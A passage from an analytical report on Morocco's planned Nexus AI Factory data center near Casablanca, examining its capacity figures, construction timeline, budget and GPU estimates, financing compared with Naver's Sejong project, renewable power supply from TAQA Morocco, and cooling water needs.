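Daoudi, citing the trade publication London Construction Magazine, also writes that the Casablanca site will follow Nvidia's reference architecture for Vera Rubin NVL72 systems. An NVL72 system links 72 GPUs in a single rack so that they can work almost as one large processor. The reference architecture is Nvidia's blueprint for cloud companies connecting many such racks, so developers who follow it don't have to design the computing halls from scratch.

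The change from Blackwell makes sense for a data center that will open in 2027 at the earliest. Customers will compare its prices with those of competitors that use newer chips, and newer chips usually do more work for each unit of electricity. The building's designers would also want to settle on a chip generation during the concept stage, because they need to know how much power each rack draws and how much heat the cooling system must remove.

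The second detail is a planned total of 180 MW for the whole Nexus AI Factory, instead of the 500 MW usually reported. Nexus may have scaled back its plans. The 180 MW figure appeared alongside new information about the design team, so it probably came from one of the companies involved. The North Africa Post gave 500 MW five days later, but it may have copied that figure from older articles.

The two numbers may also measure different things. In June 2025 Naver described a data center that would expand to 500 MW, but Nexus wrote in its release that the full program would be "powered by up to 500 MW of renewable energy". Read literally, that is the capacity of the wind and solar farms, which produce much less on average than their rated maximum. A good Moroccan wind farm averages perhaps 40% of its maximum, so the output of 500 MW of turbines would average about 200 MW over a year, roughly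 matching the needs of a 180 MW complex. This is an inference from arithmetic, and neither company has explained the difference this way.

The 180 MW figure seems the better guide to Nexus's current plans, because it is more recent and came with engineering details. However, it comes from a single magazine article, and Nvidia was still using 500 MW less than three weeks earlier. The difference has little effect on the next two years, because Nexus has published no timetable for anything beyond the first two phases, which would make up 20% of a 180 MW complex.

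### What has to happen before the site can open

After signing a memorandum, a developer normally has to secure land, permits, a grid connection, finance and chips, then build and test the data center. Several of these steps can proceed at the same time, but lenders often want to see land, permits and power in place before they release money. The coverage of Nexus shows only the land as settled, and even that is somewhat uncertain.

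The choice of location became public in early 2026. Saeed's *Morocco moves closer to $1.2bln AI data centre project*, citing the newsletter Africa Intelligence, reports that the consortium had selected an area outside Casablanca. On 2 March, according to Techsoma, the regional council adopted three framework agreements to turn the 666 hectares into industrial and logistics zones. The decision was not specific to the data center.

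The plot that Nexus reportedly bought from Princess Lalla Meryem covers 20 hectares. Yabiladi's *Morocco*, a short news item that also relies on Africa Intelligence, adds that the sale went through a holding company, Unihold, and that the plot is for the 16 MW first phase. It is unclear whether the plot lies inside the council's 666 hectares. If it doesn't, the council's decision was less important to Nexus than the coverage implied.

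The Nouaceur plot covers 20 hectares, so land should not limit Nexus for a long time. In London, the developer Pure DC (2026) is adding about 70 MW to its Brent Cross campus with a building whose floor area is 23,186 square meters, less than an eighth of the area of the Nouaceur plot.

Nexus does not appear to have applied for its main permits yet, since FiveNines is still preparing the design that the application needs. Clyde & Co's *Legal aspects of data centres in Africa* explains that most African countries have no law specifically for data centers. Developers instead have to satisfy separate rules on land use, the environment, investment, telecoms and data protection. Support from two ministries may help Nexus get quick decisions. The September 2026 election could affect that support, but the memorandum does not lapse if a minister leaves office, because the parties to it are ministries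 and an agency.

The grid connection is often the slowest part of a data center project. A large data center takes electricity at high voltage and needs a substation to lower it to a usable level. Norton Rose Fulbright's *AI and the construction industry* notes that many data center projects now include their own substation. The choice of Fonto Energy as substation partner suggests that Nexus will too. Large transformers often take more than a year to arrive, so Nexus would have to order them well before the building is ready. The agreement with TAQA Morocco concerns the supply of power, but Nexus also needs permission and equipment to draw that power from the grid. None of the coverage mentions a signed connection agreement.

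The coverage also does not report a signed loan or a chip order. Nexus can delay the chip order until construction is under way, so that the chips don't lose value in a warehouse, but it needs financing earlier because builders and transformer makers expect payments from the start.

Construction comes next. In April, *How Morocco Just Signed Africa's Boldest Bet on Artificial Intelligence* described the plain at Nouaceur as still without cranes, and in October the designers had not finished the concept. Once a data center is built, engineers test it for weeks or months before customers can use it. They run the cooling at full load, cut the power to see whether the backup takes over, and check that thousands of chips can communicate without errors.

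### Whether Nexus can open in 2027

Nexus announced FiveNines in early October 2026, leaving just under fifteen months until the end of 2027. Comparable projects are taking longer than that, even when they started further along.

The most similar project is in Egypt, where the government announced an AI data center with Nvidia technology in September 2026. Its first stage has the same 20 MW capacity as the Casablanca site, and The Peninsula's *Egypt moves to build $1 bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech* (2026) reports that it will take three years. If Nexus also took three years, it would open in spring 2029 counting from the memorandum, or in the second half of 2029 counting from October 2026.

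Two London projects have similar schedules. Pure DC appointed the builder for its Brent Cross extension in May 2026 and expects to finish in the second quarter of 2029. At Hayes in west London, construction was to start in mid-2026 and the first of three buildings to open in early 2029, according to DCNN's *Data Centre Projects*. Although the Hayes developer had already secured its power contracts, the high-voltage supply is not due until October 2027. Nexus will probably need less time, because both projects are several times larger than the Casablanca site and building in London is slow.

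Smaller sites can open sooner. DCNN's *Data Centre Build News & Insights* describes a 5 MW data center in Valencia that is due to open in 2027, but it is already under construction and has about a quarter of the capacity planned near Casablanca.

FiveNines' project in Europe provides another check on the schedule. Tarre reports that the 9.6 MW data center took 832,000 working hours, with 560 workers on site at the busiest time. A constant crew of 560 working 40-hour weeks would have needed about 37 weeks. But building sites have far fewer workers at the start and end, and with an average crew of half the maximum, the work would have taken about seventeen months. On that estimate, Nexus would miss the end of 2027 even if construction had begun on the day it announced FiveNines.

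Data centers can be built much faster in special conditions. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, says it got its first large cluster in Memphis running in 122 days in 2024. But xAI moved into an empty factory and used gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. Nexus is starting from bare land and has promised to run on renewable electricity. Its modular method would save some time, because a factory could make the power and cooling units while workers prepare the ground, but it would not shorten the wait for permits or a grid connection.

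If the remaining design work and permits take six months, and construction and testing take another fifteen to twenty, the first phase would open in the second half of 2028. That assumes the money is available on time and nothing serious goes wrong with the grid connection. The full 16 or 20 MW near Casablanca is unlikely to be ready by the end of 2027, though Nexus could open a small part of the site that year, perhaps a few megawatts in prefabricated units, and present that as the launch.

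The target of 36 MW by then is even less realistic, because it depends on the second site, in northern Morocco. The October reports give no exact location or design team for that site and mention no permit work. It seems to be no further along than Nouaceur was in early 2026.

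## What $1.2 billion buys, and who pays

Under the April agreement, the first two phases of the Nexus AI Factory cost 12 billion dirhams ($1.28 billion at Ecofin Agency's exchange rate) for 36 MW, or about $36 million per megawatt. The Nouaceur site costs about $33 million per megawatt and the northern site about $37 million. Nexus hasn't explained the difference, but a separate site needs its own substation, and Nexus may expect to pay more for chips it buys later.

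At $36 million per megawatt, the 180 MW that Daoudi reported in October would cost about $6.4 billion. The 500 MW usually cited would cost about $18 billion, roughly a tenth of Morocco's annual economic output. Nexus would need about $5 billion more than the announced $1.2 billion to reach 180 MW, and over $16 billion more to reach 500 MW. These estimates are rough because chip prices will change before anyone builds the later phases.

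### The price of a megawatt elsewhere

Most of the money in an AI data center goes to chips. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia's products make up about $35 billion. Per megawatt, that is about $35 million for the GPUs and the network that links them, and $15 million to $25 million for the building, power supply, cooling and everything else. Huang has an interest in quoting a high number because it implies large future sales for Nvidia.

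But a project in South Korea supports the estimate. Naver, a member of the 2025 Moroccan consortium, is turning its Gak Sejong data center into an AI factory with Nvidia and the Canadian asset manager Brookfield. *Big AI ambitions, cautious lenders* (Choi, 2026) puts the cost at $10 billion for 200 MW, or $50 million per megawatt. Naver already had a working data center, while Nexus is starting from bare land.

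Per megawatt, the Moroccan budget is almost 30% below the Korean one. The gap may be wider, because Nexus's 36 MW is IT load, meaning power for the computing equipment alone. If Naver's 200 MW covers the whole site, including cooling, then its cost per megawatt of IT load is more than $50 million.

### How many GPUs would fit in 36 MW

Nexus has not published how many GPUs it plans to install, but the number can be estimated from the power draw of an NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs. A Blackwell rack draws about 130 kilowatts. A Vera Rubin rack, the type now planned for Casablanca, draws roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts, depending on how hard the operator runs it.

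The Sejong project gives a second estimate. NVIDIA's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future* gives roughly 100,000 GPUs for the 200 MW site, or one for every 2 kilowatts. At that ratio, 36 MW would power about 18,000 GPUs.

| Basis of the estimate | Power per GPU | GPUs in 16 MW | GPUs in 36 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell racks at 130 kW | 1.8 kW | 8,900 | 19,900 |
| Vera Rubin racks at 190 kW | 2.6 kW | 6,100 | 13,600 |
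| Vera Rubin racks at 230 kW | 3.2 kW | 5,000 | 11,300 |
| Naver's ratio at Sejong | 2.0 kW | 8,000 | 18,000 |

The rack estimates are slightly too high because they leave no power for storage, ordinary servers and network switches. If that equipment uses a tenth of the power, the two Moroccan sites would hold between 10,000 and 12,000 Vera Rubin GPUs.

That is well below 18,000, and the Sejong ratio is hard to reconcile with Vera Rubin racks. At 190 kilowatts per rack, 200 MW would run only about 76,000 GPUs, even if the racks used all of the power. Telecompaper's *Naver, Brookfield and Nvidia expand GAK Sejong AI factory to 200 MW* describes a mix of Vera Rubin and Blackwell GPUs, which probably explains part of the discrepancy because Blackwell GPUs use less power each.

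Nvidia's power software may explain the rest. A rack's rating is close to the most it can draw, and the racks in a large site rarely all peak at once. The software moves power between chips as their work changes, so an operator can install more chips than the site could run at full power at once. According to Tech Times' *Naver, Nvidia Seal 1GW AI Factory Plan* (2026), Nvidia says this allows up to 40% more GPUs within the same power limit. Adding the full 40% to 76,000 GPUs gives about 106,000, close to the number announced for Sejong. The same increase would raise the higher Moroccan estimate from 12,000 to about 17,000. But 40% is the vendor's best case, and the extra chips would add to the cost.

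A reasonable estimate for the first two phases is therefore 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs, with the lower half of that range more likely if Nexus uses only Vera Rubin. Cassava planned 12,000 GPUs across five African countries. NVIDIA announced in 2025 that Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, would start with 18,000 Blackwell GPUs and might install several hundred thousand within five years, using up to 500 MW. By 2025 xAI had 200,000 GPUs at its Memphis site, at least eleven times as many as Nexus could fit in 36 MW.

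The Moroccan GPUs would also be split between two distant sites. Companies that train the largest models want as many GPUs as possible in one place, because the chips constantly exchange results. With 5,000 to 8,000 GPUs, Nouaceur could train medium-sized models, adapt existing ones, and serve many users. It would be too small to compete with the leading laboratories in training new models.

### Whether the budget is enough

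An ordinary data center without its computers costs very roughly $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. Nexus's budget is $36 million per megawatt, so it must include a lot of chips. If the buildings, power and cooling cost $12 million per megawatt, $24 million remains for computing equipment, about two thirds of the $35 million in Huang's estimate.

The budget looks more adequate when measured per GPU. Sejong costs about $100,000 per GPU with all other costs included. At that price, $1.28 billion would pay for 12,800 GPUs, slightly more than the Vera Rubin chips that would fit in 36 MW without Nvidia's power software. On this measure, Nexus has enough money to fill both sites. The comparison probably overstates what Nexus can buy, because some of Naver's GPUs will be the older Blackwell type and Naver has less to build.

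The $36 million is plausible but leaves little room for a rise in chip prices or an expensive grid connection, and Nexus set the budget before FiveNines had studied whether the site was feasible. If the money runs short, Nexus could open with part of the hall empty and buy the remaining chips once customers have signed. It could also rent chips from a finance company, which would take them out of the construction budget. Chips are the largest expense, but it is unclear from the April announcements whether the 12 billion dirhams covers all of them, which makes the headline figure hard to judge.

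### How Naver is paying for Sejong

The investors in the Korean AI factory are known. According to the July announcement (NVIDIA, 2026), Nvidia planned to invest $1 billion in Naver, Brookfield would provide up to $9 billion, and Naver would pay the rest. Brookfield's offer was nonbinding at that stage, and Nvidia would invest only if Naver finalized at least $9 billion in committed financing from other sources.

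In its press release, the Korean company Naver announced that new investments "will increase" the site's capacity to 200 MW (NAVER, 2026), while Nvidia more cautiously called the same plan "a proposed expansion". Naver then described the structure in a regulatory filing on 3 August, and Edaily reproduced the diagram. In September, after its chief executive had visited Naver's offices, Brookfield said it would continue the partnership in later phases once it had financed the first (Nam, 2026).

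Even so, Korean banks and securities firms hesitated. Choi reported in October that they doubted the demand for AI data centers and their profitability. A lender to an AI data center has to assess the building and its tenants, as with an ordinary data center, but also whether customers will use the GPUs enough for the project to repay billions of dollars. The GPUs also lose value much faster than a building does.

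Naver and Brookfield signed the contract on 27 October. Brookfield will set up a company that will spend up to $9 billion on GPUs and data center facilities. Naver's cloud subsidiary will buy computing from that company and resell it to customers, paying fees that depend on its revenue, according to 김 (2026), in *네이버 브룩필드와 90억 달러 'AI 팩토리' 인프라 정식 계약*. This spares Naver most of the initial cost. Brookfield will own all the new company's shares, but Naver must include it in its accounts as a subsidiary because Naver controls it. Telecompaper's *Naver seals USD 9 bln Brookfield deal for AI factory expansion* identifies the investor as Brookfield's AI Infrastructure Fund.

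The contract also met Nvidia's condition. Once Nvidia completes its $1 billion investment, it will hold about 4.5% of Naver and become the company's third-largest shareholder (정, 2026, *네이버, 브룩필드와 12조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯엔비디아도 곧 3대 주주로*).

In return, Naver guaranteed Brookfield that it will pay its cloud subsidiary's fees if the subsidiary cannot, up to an estimated 18.74 trillion won (about $14 billion) through the end of 2034. That is roughly one and a half times what Brookfield is putting in and, according to 김, almost 65% of Naver's equity. Naver says the guarantee is meant to build trust and involves no actual spending, which is true only as long as the subsidiary can pay.

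*최수연이 내세운 ‘2조 AI 수주’...브룩필드는 첫 고객 계약보다 긴 네이버 보증을 받았다* (전, 2026) reports that Naver's subsidiary must pay for each batch of equipment for six years, while the first customer has signed for only four or five, depending on the chip. If that customer does not renew, Naver will need a new one for the last year or two. The October filing gives no minimum fee for periods without revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much Naver would owe while the machines stood idle. The guarantee also covers damages and contractual penalties, which are not part of the 18.74 trillion won.

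Naver has taken on much of the risk that demand will fall short, so Brookfield's decision to invest does not prove that the lenders' doubts about demand were wrong. Naver had revenue of $8.18 billion in 2025 and can make a promise that Nexus, founded that year, could not make on its own.

Soon after the contract, Naver also found a customer, a US company that runs AI models for other businesses. The deal, announced on 12 November, is worth 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion). Lee (2026), in *Naver clinches $1.5 bil. AI computing deal with US firm*, puts the order at 20 MW and reports that Naver is negotiating with more than ten other companies. Naver will install equipment in stages as it confirms demand, so it does not have to buy all 100,000 GPUs before it knows who will rent them.

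The price helps explain why investors would consider a project like Nexus. An order of $1.5 billion for 20 MW over four to five years works out to $15 million to $19 million per megawatt a year. If Nexus earned the same from its 36 MW, its revenue would match the construction budget in about two years, though it would also have to pay for electricity, staff and interest. Nexus may have to charge less, because the 2025 consortium promised Europe cheaper computing. But a single 20 MW order would more than fill Nouaceur's 16 MW, and a lender could treat it as the main source of repayment.

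### What is public about the Moroccan money

Nexus has disclosed far less about its funding. The digital ministry's statement, as reported by Ecofin Agency, divides the 12 billion dirhams between the two phases but not between shareholders and lenders. No public document shows that anyone has committed the money, although The North Africa Post described the project in October as "backed by a US$ 1.2 billion investment" without naming a funder.

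Equity, the money that owners put in and lose first if a project fails, would probably come from Nexus's shareholders. Lloyds Capital is the obvious candidate because it helped found Nexus. But neither company has announced how much Lloyds Capital will invest, and its role as a founder doesn't show that it can finance Nexus's largest project. Nvidia is not known to have committed any equity.

Developers usually borrow most of the cost of a data center. If Nexus borrowed 70%, its lenders would provide about $900 million and its owners about $380 million. The lenders would want reliable customers, or a guarantee from a company that could afford to repay them. Brookfield's *$100 Billion Investment Program* gives priority to "highly creditworthy counterparties and contracted cash flows". If an investor asked for a guarantee on the scale of the Korean one, Nexus would need someone to promise roughly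 $2 billion.

The Moroccan terms do not commit Naver to pay anything. Naver could still guarantee the loan, since it was in the 2025 consortium and now has experience of such a deal. However, the Sejong guarantee already equals almost two thirds of its equity, which leaves less room for another. TAQA Morocco or the Moroccan state could also support the loan, though neither has announced plans to do so.

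Nexus's age alone should not prevent it from raising this much money. Nscale, another London-based AI infrastructure company, was founded only in 2024. Nscale (2026) announced in August that it had closed two financings totaling about $3 billion, more than twice the Nexus budget, for sites in Texas and North Carolina. Both have investment-grade ratings, meaning the rating agencies consider the risk of default fairly low. However, Nexus has so far announced only a budget, not a completed financing.

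State aid could cover part of the cost. Morocco's investment charter, a 2022 law, allows cash grants of up to 30% of an investor's eligible spending, and investors in strategic projects worth at least 2 billion dirhams can negotiate their own terms. Both Nexus phases exceed that amount. A 30% grant on the entire budget would be 3.6 billion dirhams, or about $380 million, although the eligible spending would probably be smaller. The investment ministry and AMDIE both signed the April memorandum, so Nexus has had an opportunity to request a grant, but there is no public sign that it has received one. The state usually pays such grants after an investor has started spending, so Nexus would still need other money to begin construction.

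Chip financing is the part of the plan with the least public detail. A company set up for the purpose, like Brookfield's, could buy the GPUs and rent them to Nexus, or a lender could accept the GPUs as security for a loan. Nexus has announced neither arrangement. In either case, the financier would want its money back within a few years, before newer chips made the old ones hard to rent out. Even a lender financing only the building would want to know who will pay for the chips, because the building can't earn anything without them.

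A signed financing agreement for the Nouaceur phase would settle most of this if it named the lenders and shareholders, gave the amount each will provide, and specified whether the total includes the GPUs. Another statement of support, or even a named investor, would not be enough. Brookfield was linked to Sejong from July, but its $9 billion commitment became binding only at the end of October.

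Outsiders know so much about Sejong partly because Naver is a listed company and Korean rules require it to report large commitments. Nexus is private and has no such duty, but the public can check British company filings for signs of its financing. When a British company pledges assets to a lender, it normally has to register the pledge within 21 days. The London company's first accounts, due by mid-December 2026 unless it has changed its accounting dates, should also show whether it holds substantial money or debts. These filings would not show loans Nexus took out through a separate Moroccan company.

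## Whether the site can run on renewable power

Nexus has promised since 2025 that its Moroccan data centers will run entirely on renewable electricity from TAQA Morocco, which still generates all its electricity from coal. A single wind farm could generate about as much electricity in a year as the first two phases would use, but supplying renewable power every hour is much harder.

### What the TAQA agreement contains

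The power deal came before the April memorandum. In June 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that the consortium had signed a "strategic renewable energy supply agreement" with TAQA. A few days later, in a release published by Startup Recipe, Nexus called it a "strategic agreement" covering up to 500 MW. By April 2026, it was a "strategic partnership" to supply the first two phases, according to Developing Telecoms.

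These accounts give no details beyond the 500 MW, such as a price, a start date, a duration or the name of a wind or solar farm. A power purchase agreement, the usual contract between a generator and a large customer, would specify all of these. The partners may have signed one and kept it private, since companies rarely publish what they pay for electricity. An agreement to work out the terms later seems more likely, because Nexus has since cut the first phase from 40 MW to 16 MW and added a second site.

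TAQA Morocco has said little about the deal. The milestones for 2025 in TAQA Morocco's *Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) are an infrastructure program with the Moroccan government and two memoranda with British and Japanese state lenders. The company's list of press releases has no entry for June 2025, when its partners announced the consortium. In its results statement of 27 March 2026, less than two weeks before the signing in Marrakech, TAQA Morocco (2026) described its wind, hydrogen and water projects but no data center. (The word "Nexus" appears often in the annual report, but there it refers to the company's "Water-Energy Nexus" strategy.)

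TAQA Morocco may have been silent only because the deal is small. The company earned about 0.73 dirhams per kilowatt-hour in 2025. At that price, supplying 36 MW all year would bring in about 230 million dirhams, or 2% of its revenue. But its published history includes a memorandum to supply renewable power to a single customer, the cable maker Nexans. In spring 2026, 7news reported that TAQA Morocco was "looking at" low-carbon energy platforms that could host data centers, which sounds like early planning.

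### TAQA Morocco's coal plant and its first wind farm

TAQA Morocco's only operating plant is Jorf Lasfar, a coal-fired power station on the coast southwest of Casablanca. It has 2,056 MW of capacity and generated 14,487 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2025. That is over 30% of national demand, according to The North Africa Post's *TAQA Morocco Secures $133 Mln Green Funding* (2026). ONEE, the state utility, has agreed to buy the plant's output until 2044. ONEE also pays TAQA Morocco to keep the plant available, which came to 4 billion dirhams in 2025. These payments limit how much ONEE would save by using the plant less.

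TAQA Morocco's *Rapport ESG 2025* (2026) sets a target of cutting the company's carbon intensity by 25% between 2022 and 2030. Carbon intensity means emissions per unit of electricity, so the company could meet the target without burning less coal if it added about 1,500 MW of new wind power.

TAQA Morocco's first renewable plant will be Boujmil, a wind farm in northern Morocco. The company announced on 3 November 2026 that it had arranged financing for the first 96 MW, which will cost about 1.3 billion dirhams (Sy, 2026, *Maroc : TAQA Morocco boucle le financement de Boujmil*). It had expected to do so by the end of June. Construction began in late 2025, before the loans were in place, and the first power is due in the second half of 2027 (Semlali, 2026, *Éolien : TAQA Morocco boucle le financement de la phase I*). Boujmil will therefore probably be running before the data center at Nouaceur.

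TAQA Morocco plans about 4,800 MW of wind and solar power by 2030, but most of the projects it has listed are already assigned to other uses.

| Project | Capacity | Buyer or use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boujmil wind farm | 96 MW, later 144 MW | No buyer named | Under construction |
| Noor PV II solar plants | 96 MW | No buyer named | Awarded in 2022, not yet operating |
| Wind farms with Nareva, a Moroccan energy company | 1,200 MW | ONEE or another public body | Planned |
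| Supply for desalination | 600 MW | Desalination plants | Planned |
| Supply for water transfer | 200 MW | Pumping between river basins | Planned |
| Supply for green hydrogen, near Dakhla | Not itemized | Ammonia and industrial fuels | Feasibility studies |

A notice from Morocco's competition authority, the Conseil de la Concurrence (2026), names the buyer of the 1,200 MW. A companion notice (Conseil de la Concurrence, 2026) covers joint ventures that will generate renewable power for desalination. That leaves Boujmil and Noor PV II, which total 240 MW, as the projects most likely to have power for Nexus. TAQA Morocco's *Renewable energies* page places the Noor PV II plants at Sidi Bennour, southwest of Casablanca, and near Kelaat des Sraghna, farther inland. Other customers, including Nexans, may want some of the same electricity.

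### How much wind power Nexus would need

A 36 MW load running all year uses about 315 GWh, and a 500 MW load uses about 4,380 GWh. The nearby Khalladi wind farm is a good guide to how many turbines that would take. Its 120 MW of turbines generate 397 GWh a year before losses (Kerboute, 2026, *Huit ans après sa mise en service*). That is 3.3 GWh per megawatt, or 38% of what the turbines would produce if they always ran at full power. Khalladi is 11 km from Boujmil, according to The Wind Power's *Boujmil (Morocco)* page, so the wind should be similar. A European Investment Bank project summary (EIB, 2004) forecast a slightly higher yield for another wind farm near Tangier, about 500 GWh a year from 140 MW.

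The wind is stronger in the far south. EnterpriseAM's *Morocco's 300 MW Boujdour wind farm kicks off operations* (2023) gives the expected annual output of the farm, on the coast of Western Sahara, as 1.59 GWh. The correct unit must be TWh, since 300 MW of turbines could generate 1.59 GWh in under six hours. The farm should therefore produce about 5.3 GWh a year per megawatt of capacity.

The table leaves out cooling. The last column is an estimate based on TAQA Morocco's output. If that output, 14,487 GWh, is just over 30% of national demand, total demand is a little under 48,300 GWh.

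| Load | Use per year | Wind capacity needed in the north | Wind capacity needed in the south | Share of national demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 MW | 140 GWh | 42 MW | 26 MW | 0.3% |
| 36 MW | 315 GWh | 95 MW | 60 MW | 0.7% |
| 180 MW | 1,577 GWh | 477 MW | 298 MW | 3% |
| 500 MW | 4,380 GWh | 1,324 MW | 826 MW | 9% |

Boujmil's first phase, at 96 MW, has almost exactly the capacity needed to supply 36 MW. If cooling and electrical losses add a quarter to consumption, the two sites would use 394 GWh a year and need 119 MW of wind capacity. The first phase would then cover about 80% of their use, and the full 144 MW would more than cover it. The sites would use less whenever their chips were not fully busy.

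A 180 MW complex would need 477 MW of northern wind, which is close to 500 MW, so the larger figure may refer to the wind and solar farms. If the data center itself grew to 500 MW, the promise of entirely renewable power would be far harder to keep. It would need more wind capacity than the 1,200 MW that TAQA Morocco and Nareva plan for ONEE, and nothing of that size in TAQA Morocco's plans is set aside for Nexus. Southern wind would require fewer turbines, but the power would have to be carried north. TAQA Morocco and its partners plan a 1,400 km, 3,000 MW line from the south to the center of the country, and Nexus would use more than a quarter of its capacity. In October The North Africa Post repeated both the 500 MW figure and the renewable power promise, without naming any farms that would supply the site.

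The climate benefit also depends on whether Nexus causes anyone to build more wind or solar power. TAQA Morocco was developing Boujmil before Nexus existed. If Nexus buys the output, other Moroccan customers can't use it, and coal or gas plants may have to run more to supply them. According to 7news, the Moroccan government argues that the TAQA Morocco supply will help cut the environmental impact of AI computing. That would be true if a long contract with Nexus helped TAQA Morocco finance wind capacity it would not otherwise build, such as the remaining 48 MW at Boujmil.

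### A year's supply and an hour's supply

"100% renewable" can refer to annual or hourly matching. Under annual matching, a company buys as much renewable electricity over a year as it uses, regardless of when that electricity is generated. Hourly matching requires clean generation to cover the company's use in each hour.

Suppose the two Nexus sites draw a steady 45 MW, including cooling, and buy all the output of a 119 MW wind farm. In a strong wind the farm produces far more than the sites can use, and the surplus goes to other customers on the grid. On a calm night it produces almost nothing, and the sites draw 45 MW from whichever power stations are running, including the coal plant at Jorf Lasfar. The surpluses and shortfalls cancel out over the year, so Nexus could truthfully claim to match all its use with renewable power while depending on coal for many hours. Google has matched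 its annual use this way since 2017, yet in 2024 it calculated that about two thirds of its electricity was carbon-free when measured hour by hour.

Adding solar power would help because solar panels generate during the day and the wind often blows at night, so a mix leaves fewer hours with little or no power than either source alone. A solar farm in Morocco typically yields around 2 GWh a year per megawatt of capacity. Boujmil's first phase and Noor PV II would together produce about 510 GWh a year, almost 30% more than the two sites need, including cooling. But they would still generate little on calm nights and on cloudy days with little wind.

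Batteries could cover short gaps in wind and solar power. Supplying 45 MW through a ten-hour night takes 450 megawatt-hours of storage, which would cost roughly $70 million at $150 per kilowatt-hour, or about 6% of the project's budget. Enough storage for three calm, cloudy days would cost close to $500 million. The project could afford a battery for the night, but one large enough for every lull would probably cost more than it is worth, and the grid would be a cheaper backup.

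Large-scale storage is already coming to Morocco. The Saudi company ACWA Power has won a major project there that combines solar power with batteries, and its supplier Gotion plans a battery factory in the country, according to AAP's *Gotion High-Tech's Key Role in ACWA Power's Major Morocco Solar-Storage Project Win*. Nexus has not announced any storage of its own or said which kind of matching it means. We Are Tech Africa's *Morocco to Build Renewable-Powered Data Center and AI Institute in Dakhla* reports that the government's plan for the separate Dakhla data center specifies a dedicated solar and wind farm.

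Nexus could fairly argue that few data centers run on clean power every hour, and that annual matching is still better than buying ordinary grid power, as long as it describes the supply accurately to customers. European companies that report their emissions may want to know whether the power is matched hourly or only annually. A power purchase agreement that named the farms, the yearly volume and the start date would answer most of the question, and hourly meter data would answer the rest once the site opened.

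### The grid, the law and the substation

Renewables generate roughly a quarter of Morocco's electricity. Morocco often measures its progress by their share of installed capacity, which is much higher. That share was 45.5% by mid-2025, according to IEA PVPS, a solar research program of the International Energy Agency. The program expects Morocco to reach its 2030 target of 52% as early as 2028. The share of generation is lower because renewables produce less electricity per megawatt than coal. In 2025, each megawatt at the Jorf Lasfar coal plant produced about 7 GWh, more than twice as much as a megawatt at the Khalladi wind farm.

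Several sources confuse the two measures. 7news and *Corporate Power Purchase Agreements*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, both describe the 2030 target as a share of Morocco's electricity, and the guide gives the figure as 53%. The IEA PVPS total for renewable capacity includes pumped storage, which makes up 14.8% of it. Pumped storage plants push water uphill when power is plentiful and release it through turbines later. They help the grid absorb wind and solar power but use more electricity than they return.

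Moroccan law allows the arrangement Nexus needs. Law 13-09 of 2010 lets private companies generate renewable electricity, send it over the national grid and sell it to large customers. TAQA Morocco is developing both the Boujmil wind farm and Noor PV II under this law. Boujmil is about 330 km from Nouaceur, so Nexus would buy its output by contract and draw its electricity from the grid. According to DLA Piper's guide, companies get no specific financial incentive for choosing green power, although the state can offer customs and tax benefits through investment agreements.

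Nexus could also generate power on its own land under Law 82-21, a newer law on self-generation, but the plot is too small to meet the data center's needs. Even if solar panels covered all 20 hectares of the Nouaceur site, they would produce perhaps 40 GWh a year, less than a third of what the 16 MW phase needs even before cooling is counted. The amount of solar power the grid can take has also fallen slightly. According to IEA PVPS, the electricity regulator first projected 2,900 MW for 2026, then lowered the figure to 2,709 MW, below the 2,798 MW it had approved for 2025.

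Daoudi gave no voltage, capacity or completion date for the substation that Fonto Energy is to deliver. The substation does not determine whether the power is renewable, because the grid mixes electricity from all sources, but its capacity affects how much the site can grow. A 20 MW substation could serve little beyond the first phase, while a much larger one would suggest that Nexus intends to expand there. A second line into the site would reduce the risk of outages. Most data centers also keep diesel generators for emergencies, which would be a small exception to "entirely renewable".

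The grid near Casablanca, Morocco's largest industrial area, should be able to carry 16 or 20 MW if the local lines have spare capacity. At 500 MW, the site would draw power equal to about a quarter of Jorf Lasfar's capacity, and ONEE would almost certainly need new high-voltage lines. A signed connection agreement stating the capacity and date would show how much of this load ONEE has agreed to connect.

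### Water for cooling

Water is a sensitive subject in Morocco after years of drought. The infrastructure program that TAQA Morocco joined in May 2025 aims partly to address the country's "acute water scarcity", according to NTU's *UAE-backed consortium signs US$14bn Moroccan infrastructure deals* (2025). TAQA Morocco and its partners plan to build five desalination plants with a capacity of 900 million cubic meters a year and to move water from the Sebou river basin to the Oum Er-Rbia basin, which helps supply the Casablanca area. None of the plants is at Casablanca, but one is planned for Tangier and could help northern Morocco, where Nexus wants its second site. Reservoir levels vary widely from one winter to the next, so a wet year would not remove the problem for a site meant to run for decades.

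A data center's water use depends mainly on how it gets rid of heat. The Vera Rubin racks planned for Casablanca use liquid cooling, which need not consume much water. Liquid flows through metal plates on top of the chips, carries the heat away and returns in a closed loop, so the same liquid circulates for years. The loop then has to pass its heat to the air outside. Dry coolers do this with fans, like a car radiator, and use almost no water. Evaporative towers use less electricity, but they evaporate water that the site must constantly replace.

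Evaporative cooling typically uses about 1.8 liters of water for each kilowatt-hour of computing. At that rate the two sites would use around 570,000 cubic meters a year, including 250,000 at Nouaceur. The total would meet the household needs of about 16,000 people at 100 liters a day each. A 500 MW complex would use nearly 8 million cubic meters a year, which is a serious demand in a dry region.

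Nexus can avoid most of this. Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin racks to run on cooling liquid as warm as 45°C, and the air around Casablanca is well below that nearly all year. Dry coolers should therefore work most of the time, perhaps with some sprayed water or mechanical chilling during heat waves. The fans and chillers would use more electricity, and dry coolers take up more land, but Nexus has plenty of space at Nouaceur.

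If Nexus chose evaporative cooling, it could use desalinated seawater. Desalination takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, so producing all the water for both sites would take about 2 gigawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of the electricity the computers would use. It would be harder to get enough of that water to inland Nouaceur without taking it from households or farms. Nexus could also use treated wastewater.

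Water is therefore a weaker objection to the first two phases than electricity, as long as Nexus uses dry cooling. The April announcement, as Developing Telecoms reported it, includes neither a cooling method nor a water budget. FiveNines will have to choose the method during the concept design. An environmental study that sets a yearly limit on water use and names the source of the water would let residents judge the effect before construction begins.

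## How sovereign the computing would be

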